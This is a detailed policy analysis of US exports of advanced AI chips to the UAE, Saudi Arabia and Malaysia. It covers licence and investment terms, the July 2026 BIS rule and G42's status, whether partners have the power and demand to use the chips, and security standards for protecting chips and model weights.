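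Saudi Arabia and the UAE clearly agreed to invest in the United States as part of their agreements. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chipmaker, required both countries to put a dollar into AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar spent on it at home. An earlier Tom's Hardware article mentions this term only for the UAE, and the Commerce Department's own statement mentions security and reporting requirements but not investment. But in March 2026 the department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, under which both countries had agreed to invest in the United States, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, which carries a Reuters report. The one-to-one ratio still rests on press reports.

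A matching requirement limits how many chips a buyer with a fixed budget can afford, but it doesn't set a number. The cost to the investor is the capital tied up and any better return it could have earned elsewhere. Tom's Hardware exaggerates in saying the requirement would make the hardware twice as expensive, because an investor who pays for a data centre in New York owns something that earns revenue. The cost may be small for Emirati funds that were already buying into American AI companies. A poorer country with no sovereign wealth fund might not be able to meet the requirement, however trustworthy its government.

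Emirati companies are building in the United States. Core42, G42's cloud company, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business-news service. Aleria, a separate Abu Dhabi company, plans to install up to 16,000 Nvidia chips in the United States and 28 racks of a newer model in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). If each rack holds 72 GPUs, the American installation would have up to about eight times as many GPUs as the Emirati one. Neither report connects these projects to the terms of a licence, and the companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons for them.

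The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is less useful as evidence because it is too broad for an official to work out a number of chips from it. Khaleej Times describes it as covering AI infrastructure, energy and manufacturing over ten years, while *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (The National, 2026) describes the same sum as being for AI infrastructure.

The US government also released chips in stages. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the yearly supply in the reported framework, and according to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Releasing chips in batches lets the exporting government see how a partner behaves before it approves more. It is also slow. Almost six months passed between G42's approval and the first announced delivery, and Emirati leaders were becoming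 openly frustrated.

The split between American and local operators probably made the large total easier for Washington to accept. An American cloud company must obey US law wherever it puts its servers, and it has a large business at home to lose. Under the reported framework, such companies would have held four-fifths of the chips, and the UAE's national company would have controlled the rest. The UAE would still have had the data centres on its territory, along with the jobs and computing services they bring.

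Defence ties also mattered, especially after the first approvals. In its July 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, says only the UAE and India hold that status. She says this helps explain why Saudi Arabia, which started level with the UAE, still depends on a licence that the US government can revoke. She adds that BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and that it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Military cooperation may be a good reason to favour a country, but it has little bearing on how many chips that country can protect or supervise.

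### The approved list

In its July 2026 rule, BIS stopped setting numerical limits on advanced chip purchases by the UAE's most important buyers, those on its approved list. The rule also lets some of them use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers other sensitive goods, including certain military items, satellites and security equipment for data centres.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | STA | Expiry |
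|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence, with favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them | Not applicable |

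Both the ultimate consignee and every end user must be on the list, so a listed company cannot import chips for an unlisted one. The law firm Covington (2026) also stresses that listed companies are still subject to the rules on dangerous end uses. For instance, a supplier would still need a licence if it knew that G42 would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence.

Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role. BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

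The November 2026 rule on remote access left this arrangement in place. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for the UAE with an exception for preapproved entities.

### Must G42 become American?

BIS worded the 6 April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 in two ways. According to the preamble, they will have to apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by then. The note that BIS added to the regulations omits this condition, so the authorisation expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Regulatory text normally prevails over a preamble, so G42 might need a notice from BIS to keep its exemption even if it becomes a US company.

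BIS also did not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that export-control specialists were baffled by the clause and said they had never seen one like it. It might require G42 to incorporate in an American state or sell a majority stake to American investors. A middle course would be to place its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements.

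American ownership would damage one of G42's main products, "sovereign AI", which lets governments use computing services while keeping legal and political control of their data. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from a US company even if the company stores it abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch.

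According to EnterpriseAM, the US government may have set the deadline to give itself a date on which to reconsider, to gain something to trade in wider negotiations, or to get a stake in the company like those it has taken in Intel and other firms. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring G42. The UAE has some leverage because Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington, and because Emirati money helps to fund OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

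The deadline gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before April 2027, because the exemption covers receiving chips and BIS included no requirement to return those that arrive before then. A limit on quantity or a review after each large shipment would have reduced this incentive.

### Attempts to generalise the Gulf approach

The rule on large chip orders that the Trump administration considered in March 2026 would have applied similar bargaining to the whole world. Under a draft seen by Reuters, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, although a buyer could have avoided this if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, as Saudi Arabia had already given. Installations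 of up to 200,000 chips could have required visits from US export control officials, and larger ones would have triggered the demand for investment or security guarantees.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, thought the draft could help stop chips reaching China. But he objected to requiring licences for every country, which suggested to him that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The draft's thresholds support his worry, because a buyer's promise to build data centres in the United States might have been enough to get the largest orders approved, even though it would not protect the chips in the buyer's own country from theft.

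BIS submitted a rule on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows the White House's regulatory office. Tom's Hardware identifies this rule as the draft and cites a US official who told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. The Commerce Department had confirmed that it was discussing new rules, but it never endorsed the thresholds. The thresholds have no legal force, though they show how some officials were thinking.

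The American AI Exports Program, by contrast, tries to increase exports. President Trump directed the Commerce Department to set it up in his July 2025 order on exporting the American AI technology stack. Groups of companies propose complete packages, including chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. They must name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The government can then give selected packages priority access to loans, loan guarantees and other federal support.

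The order sets no amount for any country and does not exempt participants from export controls, so a consortium selling to Saudi Arabia would still need a licence for the chips. The programme could nevertheless affect how much a partner buys, because cheap finance would help countries that cannot afford a large data centre on their own. It might also work against an investment-matching requirement, because one part of the government would be lending to foreign projects while another required their owners to invest in the United States.

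### The case for large exports

Supporters argue that countries will build AI data centres in any case and that the United States is better off if they use American technology. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made this argument at Davos in January 2026. According to G42's own press release (G42, 2026), he stressed the need for trusted partners who can supply gigawatts of power and run American systems. Emirati officials say the Abu Dhabi campus could serve a market well beyond the Gulf, covering roughly half the world's population.

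Large sales can also make it harder for a partner to change suppliers. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are helping to build Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster at the centre of the Abu Dhabi campus. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf. On Chinese suppliers, Park notes that G42 has divested from Huawei, and Al Otaiba insists that his country is "not hedging".

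The ambassador's claim is too strong. Abu Dhabi's funds Adia and Mubadala still invest in China, and MGX is backing a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral. Saudi Arabia has hosted Huawei's cloud service since September 2023 and still received the same approval as the UAE in November 2025. This suggests that Gulf companies want alternatives and that American sales have not ended their dealings with China. It doesn't mean that they would fill their largest data centres with Huawei chips, which were scarce in 2025 and weaker than American ones.

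The market-share argument is a good reason to sell chips to the Gulf but a weaker reason to sell them without licences, because the November 2025 approvals already gave Nvidia the sale with US conditions attached. To justify the July rule, its supporters need to show that licensing was so slow or unpredictable that partners would have turned to other suppliers. There is some evidence of delay and frustration, but Just Security does not report any large buyer switching to Chinese chips because of it.

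The Gulf's value as extra capacity is also less certain than it was before the war. At that time, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took an average of about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a model published by two Just Security contributors. They now expect returns in the UAE to fall below American ones, even if the war adds only six months to construction, 10 per cent to non-computing building costs and a modest insurance premium. Iranian attacks have already damaged Amazon's data centres in the region. Soliman replies that Ukraine has kept building under fire, but this may persuade investors less than it would a government defending its only territory, because investors can choose Texas over Abu Dhabi.

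### The case against

Critics fear that the United States is giving away one of its main advantages in AI. Just Security points out that G42 can now legally buy millions of chips and host the most advanced models in the UAE. The 35,000 chips approved in 2025 would occupy about a fiftieth of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, so this concern is mainly about later shipments.

Owning the chips would not by itself make G42 a leading developer. It has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies, and one workforce report estimated that only about 15 per cent of AI specialists in the UAE studied there. Many of these specialists could leave if the war continues. American operators may also end up with most of the hardware, as planned in the 2025 framework, but the July rule does not guarantee this because it contains no four-to-one split.

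Another objection is that Chinese companies could rent or steal computing power they cannot buy. Just Security warned in July that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres had been conditions of export licences, so they would not apply to buyers who no longer needed licences. Talal Al Kaissi, who has an obvious interest in the matter as chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

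The remote-access objection was strong in July but is weaker now. Since November, suppliers anywhere have needed a licence if they know that a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 200 GB300 GPUs, to companies from restricted countries. This is an end-use control, and BIS said in July that its approved list does not override such controls. G42 is therefore exempt from the ordinary licence requirement but apparently not from this one. But smaller rentals remain possible, and the new control does not restore the security conditions that came with individual licences, including any that protected model weights from theft.

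The United States may also have given up bargaining power for little in return. According to Just Security, the UAE made no apparent new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would be a substantial concession if it happens. The April 2027 deadline gives Washington some leverage until then. But other governments will probably ask for the same treatment, and Israel and Saudi Arabia have strong claims to it.

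### Secret terms and the World Liberty investment

The July rule is public, but the 2025 licences and their investment terms are not, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair. Companies may have good reasons to keep prices and security arrangements confidential, but those reasons don't apply to the total number of chips approved for each country, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have set out publicly.

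Secrecy matters more here because of a large private investment. EnterpriseAM reports that Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. Just Security attributes the purchase to the UAE's national security adviser, whom it describes as G42's royal owner. It also says that the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, helped found the venture. The November 2025 chip approvals came after the purchase.

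Neither publication presents direct evidence for the allegation that the investment influenced those approvals, and the timing alone proves little. The UAE was already a military partner and a major investor, and Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same number of chips on the same day. Just Security says only that the financial ties "may also have helped" with the July rule. Whether or not the investment changed the result, there was a conflict of interest, because officials were deciding on exports worth billions of dollars to a company whose owner had a business relationship with the president's family.

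Democratic lawmakers said before the November 2026 midterm elections that they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Members of both parties have since pressed for chip export controls in the annual defence bill. According to a source Hancock quotes, Congress has limited direct power over the approvals because the executive branch issues export licences. An inquiry could still establish whether the Commerce Department applied the same investment terms to every Gulf buyer. A fixed ratio would have left less room for favouritism than terms negotiated separately with each company.

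## Whether a partner can put the compute to use

An agreement for 500,000 chips a year is of little use to a country that can power only 100,000. Absorption here means a partner's ability to install, power and run chips, and to find legitimate demand for them, within their useful life. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that advanced chips are at peak performance only briefly before the next generation appears. Servers that wait two years for a grid connection therefore lose much of their value before anyone can use them.

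### From the grid to the customer

The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including about 3 in data centres, according to figures from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At full load, the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would add a quarter to national consumption, so the country has to build new supply. One $6.1 billion project pairs 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver a steady 1 gigawatt from 2027. A new gas plant will provide another gigawatt for data centres. If both plants supplied only the campus, they would meet two-fifths of its full demand.

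Getting power to the site can be harder than generating it. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports that the research firm BMI expects grid connections to be a bigger bottleneck than generation in Malaysia, where major grid upgrades take five to ten years. Training runs put extra strain on the connection because, as Nvidia explains, the GPUs in a training cluster work in step, so their power draw rises and falls together.

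Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat. In HPE's GB300 server racks, liquid carries away about 90 per cent of it, so a hall designed for air-cooled servers would need new plumbing. Hot weather can also raise data centres' power use. In August 2026, it helped push them to a record 9.3 per cent of Malaysia's power consumption, compared with an average of 7 per cent for the year, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026).

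Khazna, the Emirati company building the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the project's announcement, according to one of its executives in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). But an enclosed building is not yet a working data centre, and The National reported in late October that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed. Reports also differ on the size of that phase. Most give 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, but officials in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave 500.

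The chips also need networking. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes blocks of 16 racks, holding 1,152 GPUs, with space set aside for the switches that connect them. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, which may become difficult in the UAE. After Iranian attacks on data centres, officials there expect to spread the campus over several sites, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

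Khazna's operations team grew from 20 people to more than 230 in under a year. A rich country can hire a few hundred technicians from abroad, but the researchers and engineers who can train large models are scarcer. The UAE educates few of its own AI specialists, whereas more than half of Saudi Arabia's studied at home, according to the workforce report that Just Security cites. The UAE therefore depends more on foreigners being willing to stay.

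The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost about $30 billion, according to Reuters. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives a similar figure for all 5 gigawatts, which looks far too low. In Malaysia, the rating agency S&P expects 2 gigawatts of new capacity over three years to need more than $20 billion for buildings and equipment alone. The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* reports that AI chips can double or quadruple that cost. S&P estimates that Malaysian banks can lend the whole sector at most about $30 billion, so much of the money will have to come from abroad.

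Investors usually want to see customers before they commit money. Humain plans to sign customers before it builds and to use their contracts to raise money, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Contract length also matters. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reports a warning that short commitments from some data-centre operators could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and grid lines.

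### How many chips fit in 5 gigawatts?

Available power roughly limits how many chips a country can run. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 350 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, the 5-gigawatt campus would hold 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of supply at the reported 500,000 a year.

Manufacturers' specifications imply a lower power requirement. A GB300 rack contains 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia, and draws between 132 and 140 kilowatts, according to HPE. That is about 1.8 to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, so 35,000 GPUs would need 64 to 68 megawatts.

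Most of the difference is probably overhead. The rack figure leaves out the cooling plant, the switches between racks and the losses in the building's power supply. Engineers measure much of this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. The Business Times gives Singapore's standard as 1.25 and the maximum in the Malaysian state of Johor as 1.8. The 35,000 GPUs would need about 80 to 85 megawatts at a PUE of 1.25 and about 115 to 123 at 1.8. Just Security's 100 megawatts is therefore reasonable for a whole site but too high for the computing equipment alone. Press reports give the Abu Dhabi campus's size as 5 gigawatts without specifying whether that covers the whole site or only the computing equipment.

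The specifications also confirm that Just Security was counting single GPUs, because the racks alone for 35,000 two-GPU modules would draw at least 128 megawatts.

Two other sources give different ratios of chips to power. The Middle East Institute assumes roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Humain plans to use 14 megawatts for about 6,000 GPUs of the current Blackwell generation and 70 megawatts for about 21,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

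| Basis | Kilowatts per GPU | GPUs in 5 gigawatts | Years of supply at 500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks alone (manufacturers) | 1.8–1.9 | 2.6–2.7 million | 5.1–5.5 |
| Middle East Institute | 2.0 | 2.5 million | 5.0 |
| Humain's Blackwell systems | 2.3 | 2.1 million | 4.3 |
| Just Security | 2.9 | 1.75 million | 3.5 |
| Humain's Vera Rubin systems | 3.3 | 1.5 million | 3.0 |

The campus would thus take three to five and a half years to fill, if the buildings were ready. Later deliveries are more likely to fill it at the faster rate because newer chips draw more power, though each also does more computing. If chip performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, as CSIS assumed, chips delivered after three and a half years would be more than three times as fast as the first ones.

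The annual rate is more informative than the total. At Just Security's ratio, 500,000 chips a year would need about 1.4 gigawatts of new capacity each year. The 200 megawatts due in 2026 could power about 70,000 chips, and all the capacity that Khazna had under construction in August, almost 370 megawatts, could power about 130,000. Other companies also build data centres in the UAE, but the country was very unlikely to have enough capacity for 500,000 chips in 2026, regardless of how many the US allowed it to import.

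### Announced and operating capacity

Most of the capacity partners have announced does not exist yet. EnterpriseAM cites figures from the property company JLL showing that the Middle East had about 1 gigawatt of data centres in operation in 2026, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned. National figures are harder to compare because companies report capacity and governments often report electricity use. Neither usually separates AI chips from ordinary servers.

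| Country | In operation | Next additions | Longer-term plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 300 MW (Khazna only, August 2026) | Almost 370 MW under construction or commissioning (Khazna only) | 5 GW campus |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's cloud is running, but without a published total in MW | 84 MW of Nvidia systems (14 MW from late 2026, 70 MW from mid-2027); 100 MW under construction at Oxagon | 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 (Humain) |
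| Malaysia | About 1.1 GW average use in 2026 | About 2 GW over three years (S&P) | 12.9 GW of demand by 2030 (energy ministry) |

Humain's plans are the furthest from what it has running. It wants 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, but the Nvidia systems it announced in October 2026 come to about a twentieth of that. It also buys from AMD and Qualcomm, so its total will be higher. The site at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, will open too late to contribute much to the 2027 target. The companies expect the first capacity there in the last quarter of 2027, but the developer's statement in CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028. In November 2026 Humain secured up to 1.1 billion riyals, about $290 million, to buy GPUs with a load of roughly 25 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.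 A second loan will pay for substations and grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, so the power supply may be ready well before the chips.

Malaysia already has more data centres operating than either Gulf state. The 1.1 gigawatts in the table comes from taking 7 per cent of the peninsula's projected electricity consumption for 2026, which CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* puts at about 142 terawatt-hours. The same article reports that data centres actually used 710 megawatts in 2025, up from 405 the year before. S&P's figure for 2025 is higher, at 850 megawatts, which it says was only 55 per cent of the capacity Malaysia had approved.

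Official forecasts of data-centre power demand in Malaysia are too inconsistent to justify any particular number of chips. In October 2026 a government report cited an energy ministry projection that this demand could reach 12.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 20.9 by 2040. According to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, seven weeks later the same ministry expected data centres to account for 21 per cent of a national demand of 49.8 gigawatts in 2050. That is about 10.5 gigawatts, half the earlier figure for 2040. The October figures may include projects that developers have proposed but will never build.

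### What happens to capacity without local customers?

Whether a country can use its chips also affects security. If its own companies and agencies can't use them all, the owners can leave the surplus idle, resell it or rent it to foreigners. Idle chips are easier to steal unnoticed because no customer will complain when they disappear. Resold chips can end up with a buyer the exporting government never approved. Rented chips stay in place, but somebody has to check the users.

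Owners are unlikely to leave a data centre underused for long, because idle chips earn nothing while they age. A 100-megawatt site would cost about $3 billion to build and equip at Abu Dhabi's prices, and an owner with much of it idle could be tempted to accept a customer without asking many questions. Malaysia now also fines data centres that use less than 85 per cent of the power they have declared, but the fine is far smaller than the loss from idle chips. It is about $2 per kilowatt a month, so if it applies to the shortfall below 85 per cent, a 100-megawatt site running at 55 per cent would pay about $62,000 a month.

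There is good evidence that foreigners use, or have reserved, much of the capacity in these countries. Of the 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems in Humain's October plan, 50 are for an unnamed American client. According to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has a preliminary agreement for up to half of the 100 megawatts at Oxagon and would serve customers worldwide from there. Johor's boom began with demand that spilled over from Singapore, which had stopped approving new data centres. The 628 megawatts that ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia is nearly as much as all the country's data centres used in 2025.

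There is also local demand. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that government bodies and businesses across Saudi Arabia already use Humain's cloud. The Emirati state oil company, ADNOC, says it has more than 200 AI applications in use or development, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither report gives the amount of compute involved, and some of this demand may not last. In Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), a senior technologist at Amazon's cloud business says many corporate AI projects have yet to produce value despite record spending on GPUs.

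Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Oracle is a partner in the project, so he had no obvious reason to understate local demand. If he is roughly right, most of the other 4 gigawatts will have to serve foreign customers.

But foreign use doesn't prove that local demand fell short. Nebius and the American client reserved their share before Humain had installed the chips, and Khazna says it has already leased the almost 700 megawatts it has running or under construction. These customers are part of the reason for building. Owners who build first and look for tenants later are a bigger worry. Malaysia's unused capacity may be a sign of building ahead of demand, though new data centres also take time to fill.

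### The case for a regional hub

Gulf officials and their supporters reply that a hub is meant to serve foreigners. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf wants to serve regions "far beyond the reach of American onshore compute", and his institute's memo names Asia and Africa. The UAE's AI minister says many countries can't build their own models and could use Emirati ones.

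A small country could have a legitimate use for millions of chips because its data centres can serve customers abroad, as American cloud companies do from data centres at home. Similarly, a port handles far more goods than its own city consumes, and that is not treated as evidence of smuggling.

The argument is weaker as a guide to how many chips to send. Being close to users in Asia and Africa helps with inference, where people are waiting for an answer, but matters little for a training run that lasts for weeks. A country's own needs also put some limit on a reasonable request, while demand from half the world could justify almost any number. Signed contracts would be better evidence of demand, and Humain's policy of finding customers first should produce them. But when the customer is another cloud company, such as Nebius, an export official who read its contract with Humain would know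 how many megawatts it had taken, but not who would eventually use the chips.

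## Whether a partner can protect chips and models

A country that can power its chips and find customers for them may still be unable to keep them safe. Someone might remove the hardware, attack the site, break into the computer systems, or copy the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Each threat needs its own defences, and a data centre may protect well against one threat but not another. These threats can come from outsiders, the operator's staff and contractors, or the host state, which controls the police, the courts and usually the power supply.

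| What needs protection | Outsiders | Insiders | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, from removal | Thieves hijack a shipment | Technicians report working chips as broken and sell them | Seizes the chips |
| Site, from attack | Missiles, drones, sabotage | Sabotage by an employee | Cuts the power or fails to defend the site |
| Systems, from intrusion | Hackers | An administrator misuses a log-in | Orders the operator to grant access |
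| Model weights, from copying | Hackers download them | An engineer copies them to a drive | Inspects the servers or pressures local staff |

Missing hardware is the easiest of these losses to notice. A full GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne. A thief could pull out single boards instead, but a paying customer would soon notice the missing capacity. The damage is also proportional to the number of chips stolen, so someone who takes 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips gets 1 per cent of its computing power.

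Model weights are much harder to protect than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out, and a thief needs only one copy to run the model on other chips.

The number of chips a partner wants is a poor guide to how much security it needs. A data centre that holds a leading developer's newest model needs all four kinds of protection even if it has few chips. One that runs only published models has no secret weights to protect, though it still has customers' data.

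### The withdrawn standard for approved data centres

In an annex to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out a detailed public standard for protecting AI chips abroad. Companies with national or universal approval had to meet it at their data centres.

The standard did not allow windows in server areas, and it required either a 24-hour patrol or an intrusion alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Some construction requirements came from the Defense Department's design criteria for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

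The computer systems had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services, plus several extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year and make the result available to BIS.

The most advanced weights had to be kept on devices that no other organisation used. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface with direct or indirect access to them. If someone could extract the whole model through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer only narrow, well-defined functions through it, such as answering queries. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes about 63 kilobytes a second. The text sent to a few hundred people chatting at once could exceed that rate, so most commercial services would have needed the narrow interface. An unrestricted 1-gigabit office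 connection could transfer the same model in a little over two hours.

The staffing rules barred operators from giving unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country, or for a company on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. Huawei, which runs a cloud service in Saudi Arabia, is on that list, so a Saudi data centre could not have let former Huawei engineers work unescorted. People who had worked for other companies from restricted countries needed extra vetting.

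The requirements also covered the chips from shipment to disposal. Operators had to plan shipments with the chip supplier, record who held the chips at each stage, and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. They also needed a verifiable way to dispose of old chips. Twice a year they had to give BIS a chip count for every facility, including chips that had failed or been lost, moved or resold.

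These duties could fall on several companies at one site. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the owner of the chips had to apply for approval. If the owner could not certify everything itself, it had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask them for written assurances.

The standard demanded strong protection against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff but offered much less against the host state. Operators needed "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but no procedure would let a private company stop an army from seizing them. The other safeguard was that a company from a middle-tier country could get national approval only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. BIS could revoke the approval if either government cancelled the arrangement. Revocation would have stopped later shipments but would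 not have protected chips already delivered.

BIS never tested the standard in practice. The baseline security obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but BIS had stopped enforcing the rule by then. It is unknown how many data centres in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could have met the standard.

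### RAND's security levels

The withdrawn standard mostly listed security measures. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, instead defined five security levels, each based on the strongest kind of attack that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Upper end of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days, $1,000 |
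| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The scale lets a government set a security goal without prescribing each security measure. If officials think China's intelligence services would make stealing a certain model a top priority, they should ask for SL5. According to RAND's report, nobody could yet reach SL5 when it was published, and developers would need help from national security agencies to do so. Taken literally, this would have meant that such a model couldn't be stored safely anywhere, including in the United States.

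The withdrawn BIS standard doesn't match any single level. Staff vetting and yearly audits are useful mainly against the criminals and insiders that SL3 covers, whereas limits on how fast data can leave resemble measures RAND recommends for defending against states. At a rough guess, a compliant site would have reached SL3 and part of SL4.

RAND's scale also has limits as a licensing tool. It deals with the security of model weights, so a site could score well while its owner secretly sold spare chips. An inspector can check whether a room has windows, but even after a good simulated attack, they would have to judge whether the defences would stop a hundred skilled people for a year. A host state can also simply enter the building, while most foreign agencies would have to work to get that access.

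### What replaced the standard

No public security standard has replaced the withdrawn one. The Remote Access Rule ended the approval programme for data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster note that the rule also removed the export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), deals with who may rent computing power and mentions no standard for guards, networks or staff.

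Some individual licences include security conditions. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said BIS was discussing the requirements with both companies and would monitor compliance. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has in practice applied many of the old rule's controls case by case.

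That may well be true, since officials who needed security terms quickly could copy a finished list. But one of the law firm's main examples is the same Commerce Department announcement, which doesn't say what the requirements are. Licence conditions also don't apply to the purchases that G42 and others on the UAE's approved list can now make without a licence.

A published description of a site's guards and alarms would help an intruder, which is a reasonable argument for keeping those details secret but not for hiding the standard itself. FedRAMP High is public, as was the entire withdrawn annex. With a published minimum, other partners would know what they have to build, and legislators could ask whether G42 had met it.

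### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

The closest thing to a public successor is a buyer's own framework. When G42 received its approval, it announced that its Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as a "technology and compliance framework" it had pioneered, would govern the deployment of the American chips (G42, 2025).

In its announcement, G42 doesn't list the framework's specific controls. Judging from the name and the setting, they presumably cover who can enter the buildings, log in to the machines and rent computing power. G42 also names no outside assessor and doesn't say which buildings the framework covers or whether it protects model weights as well as chips.

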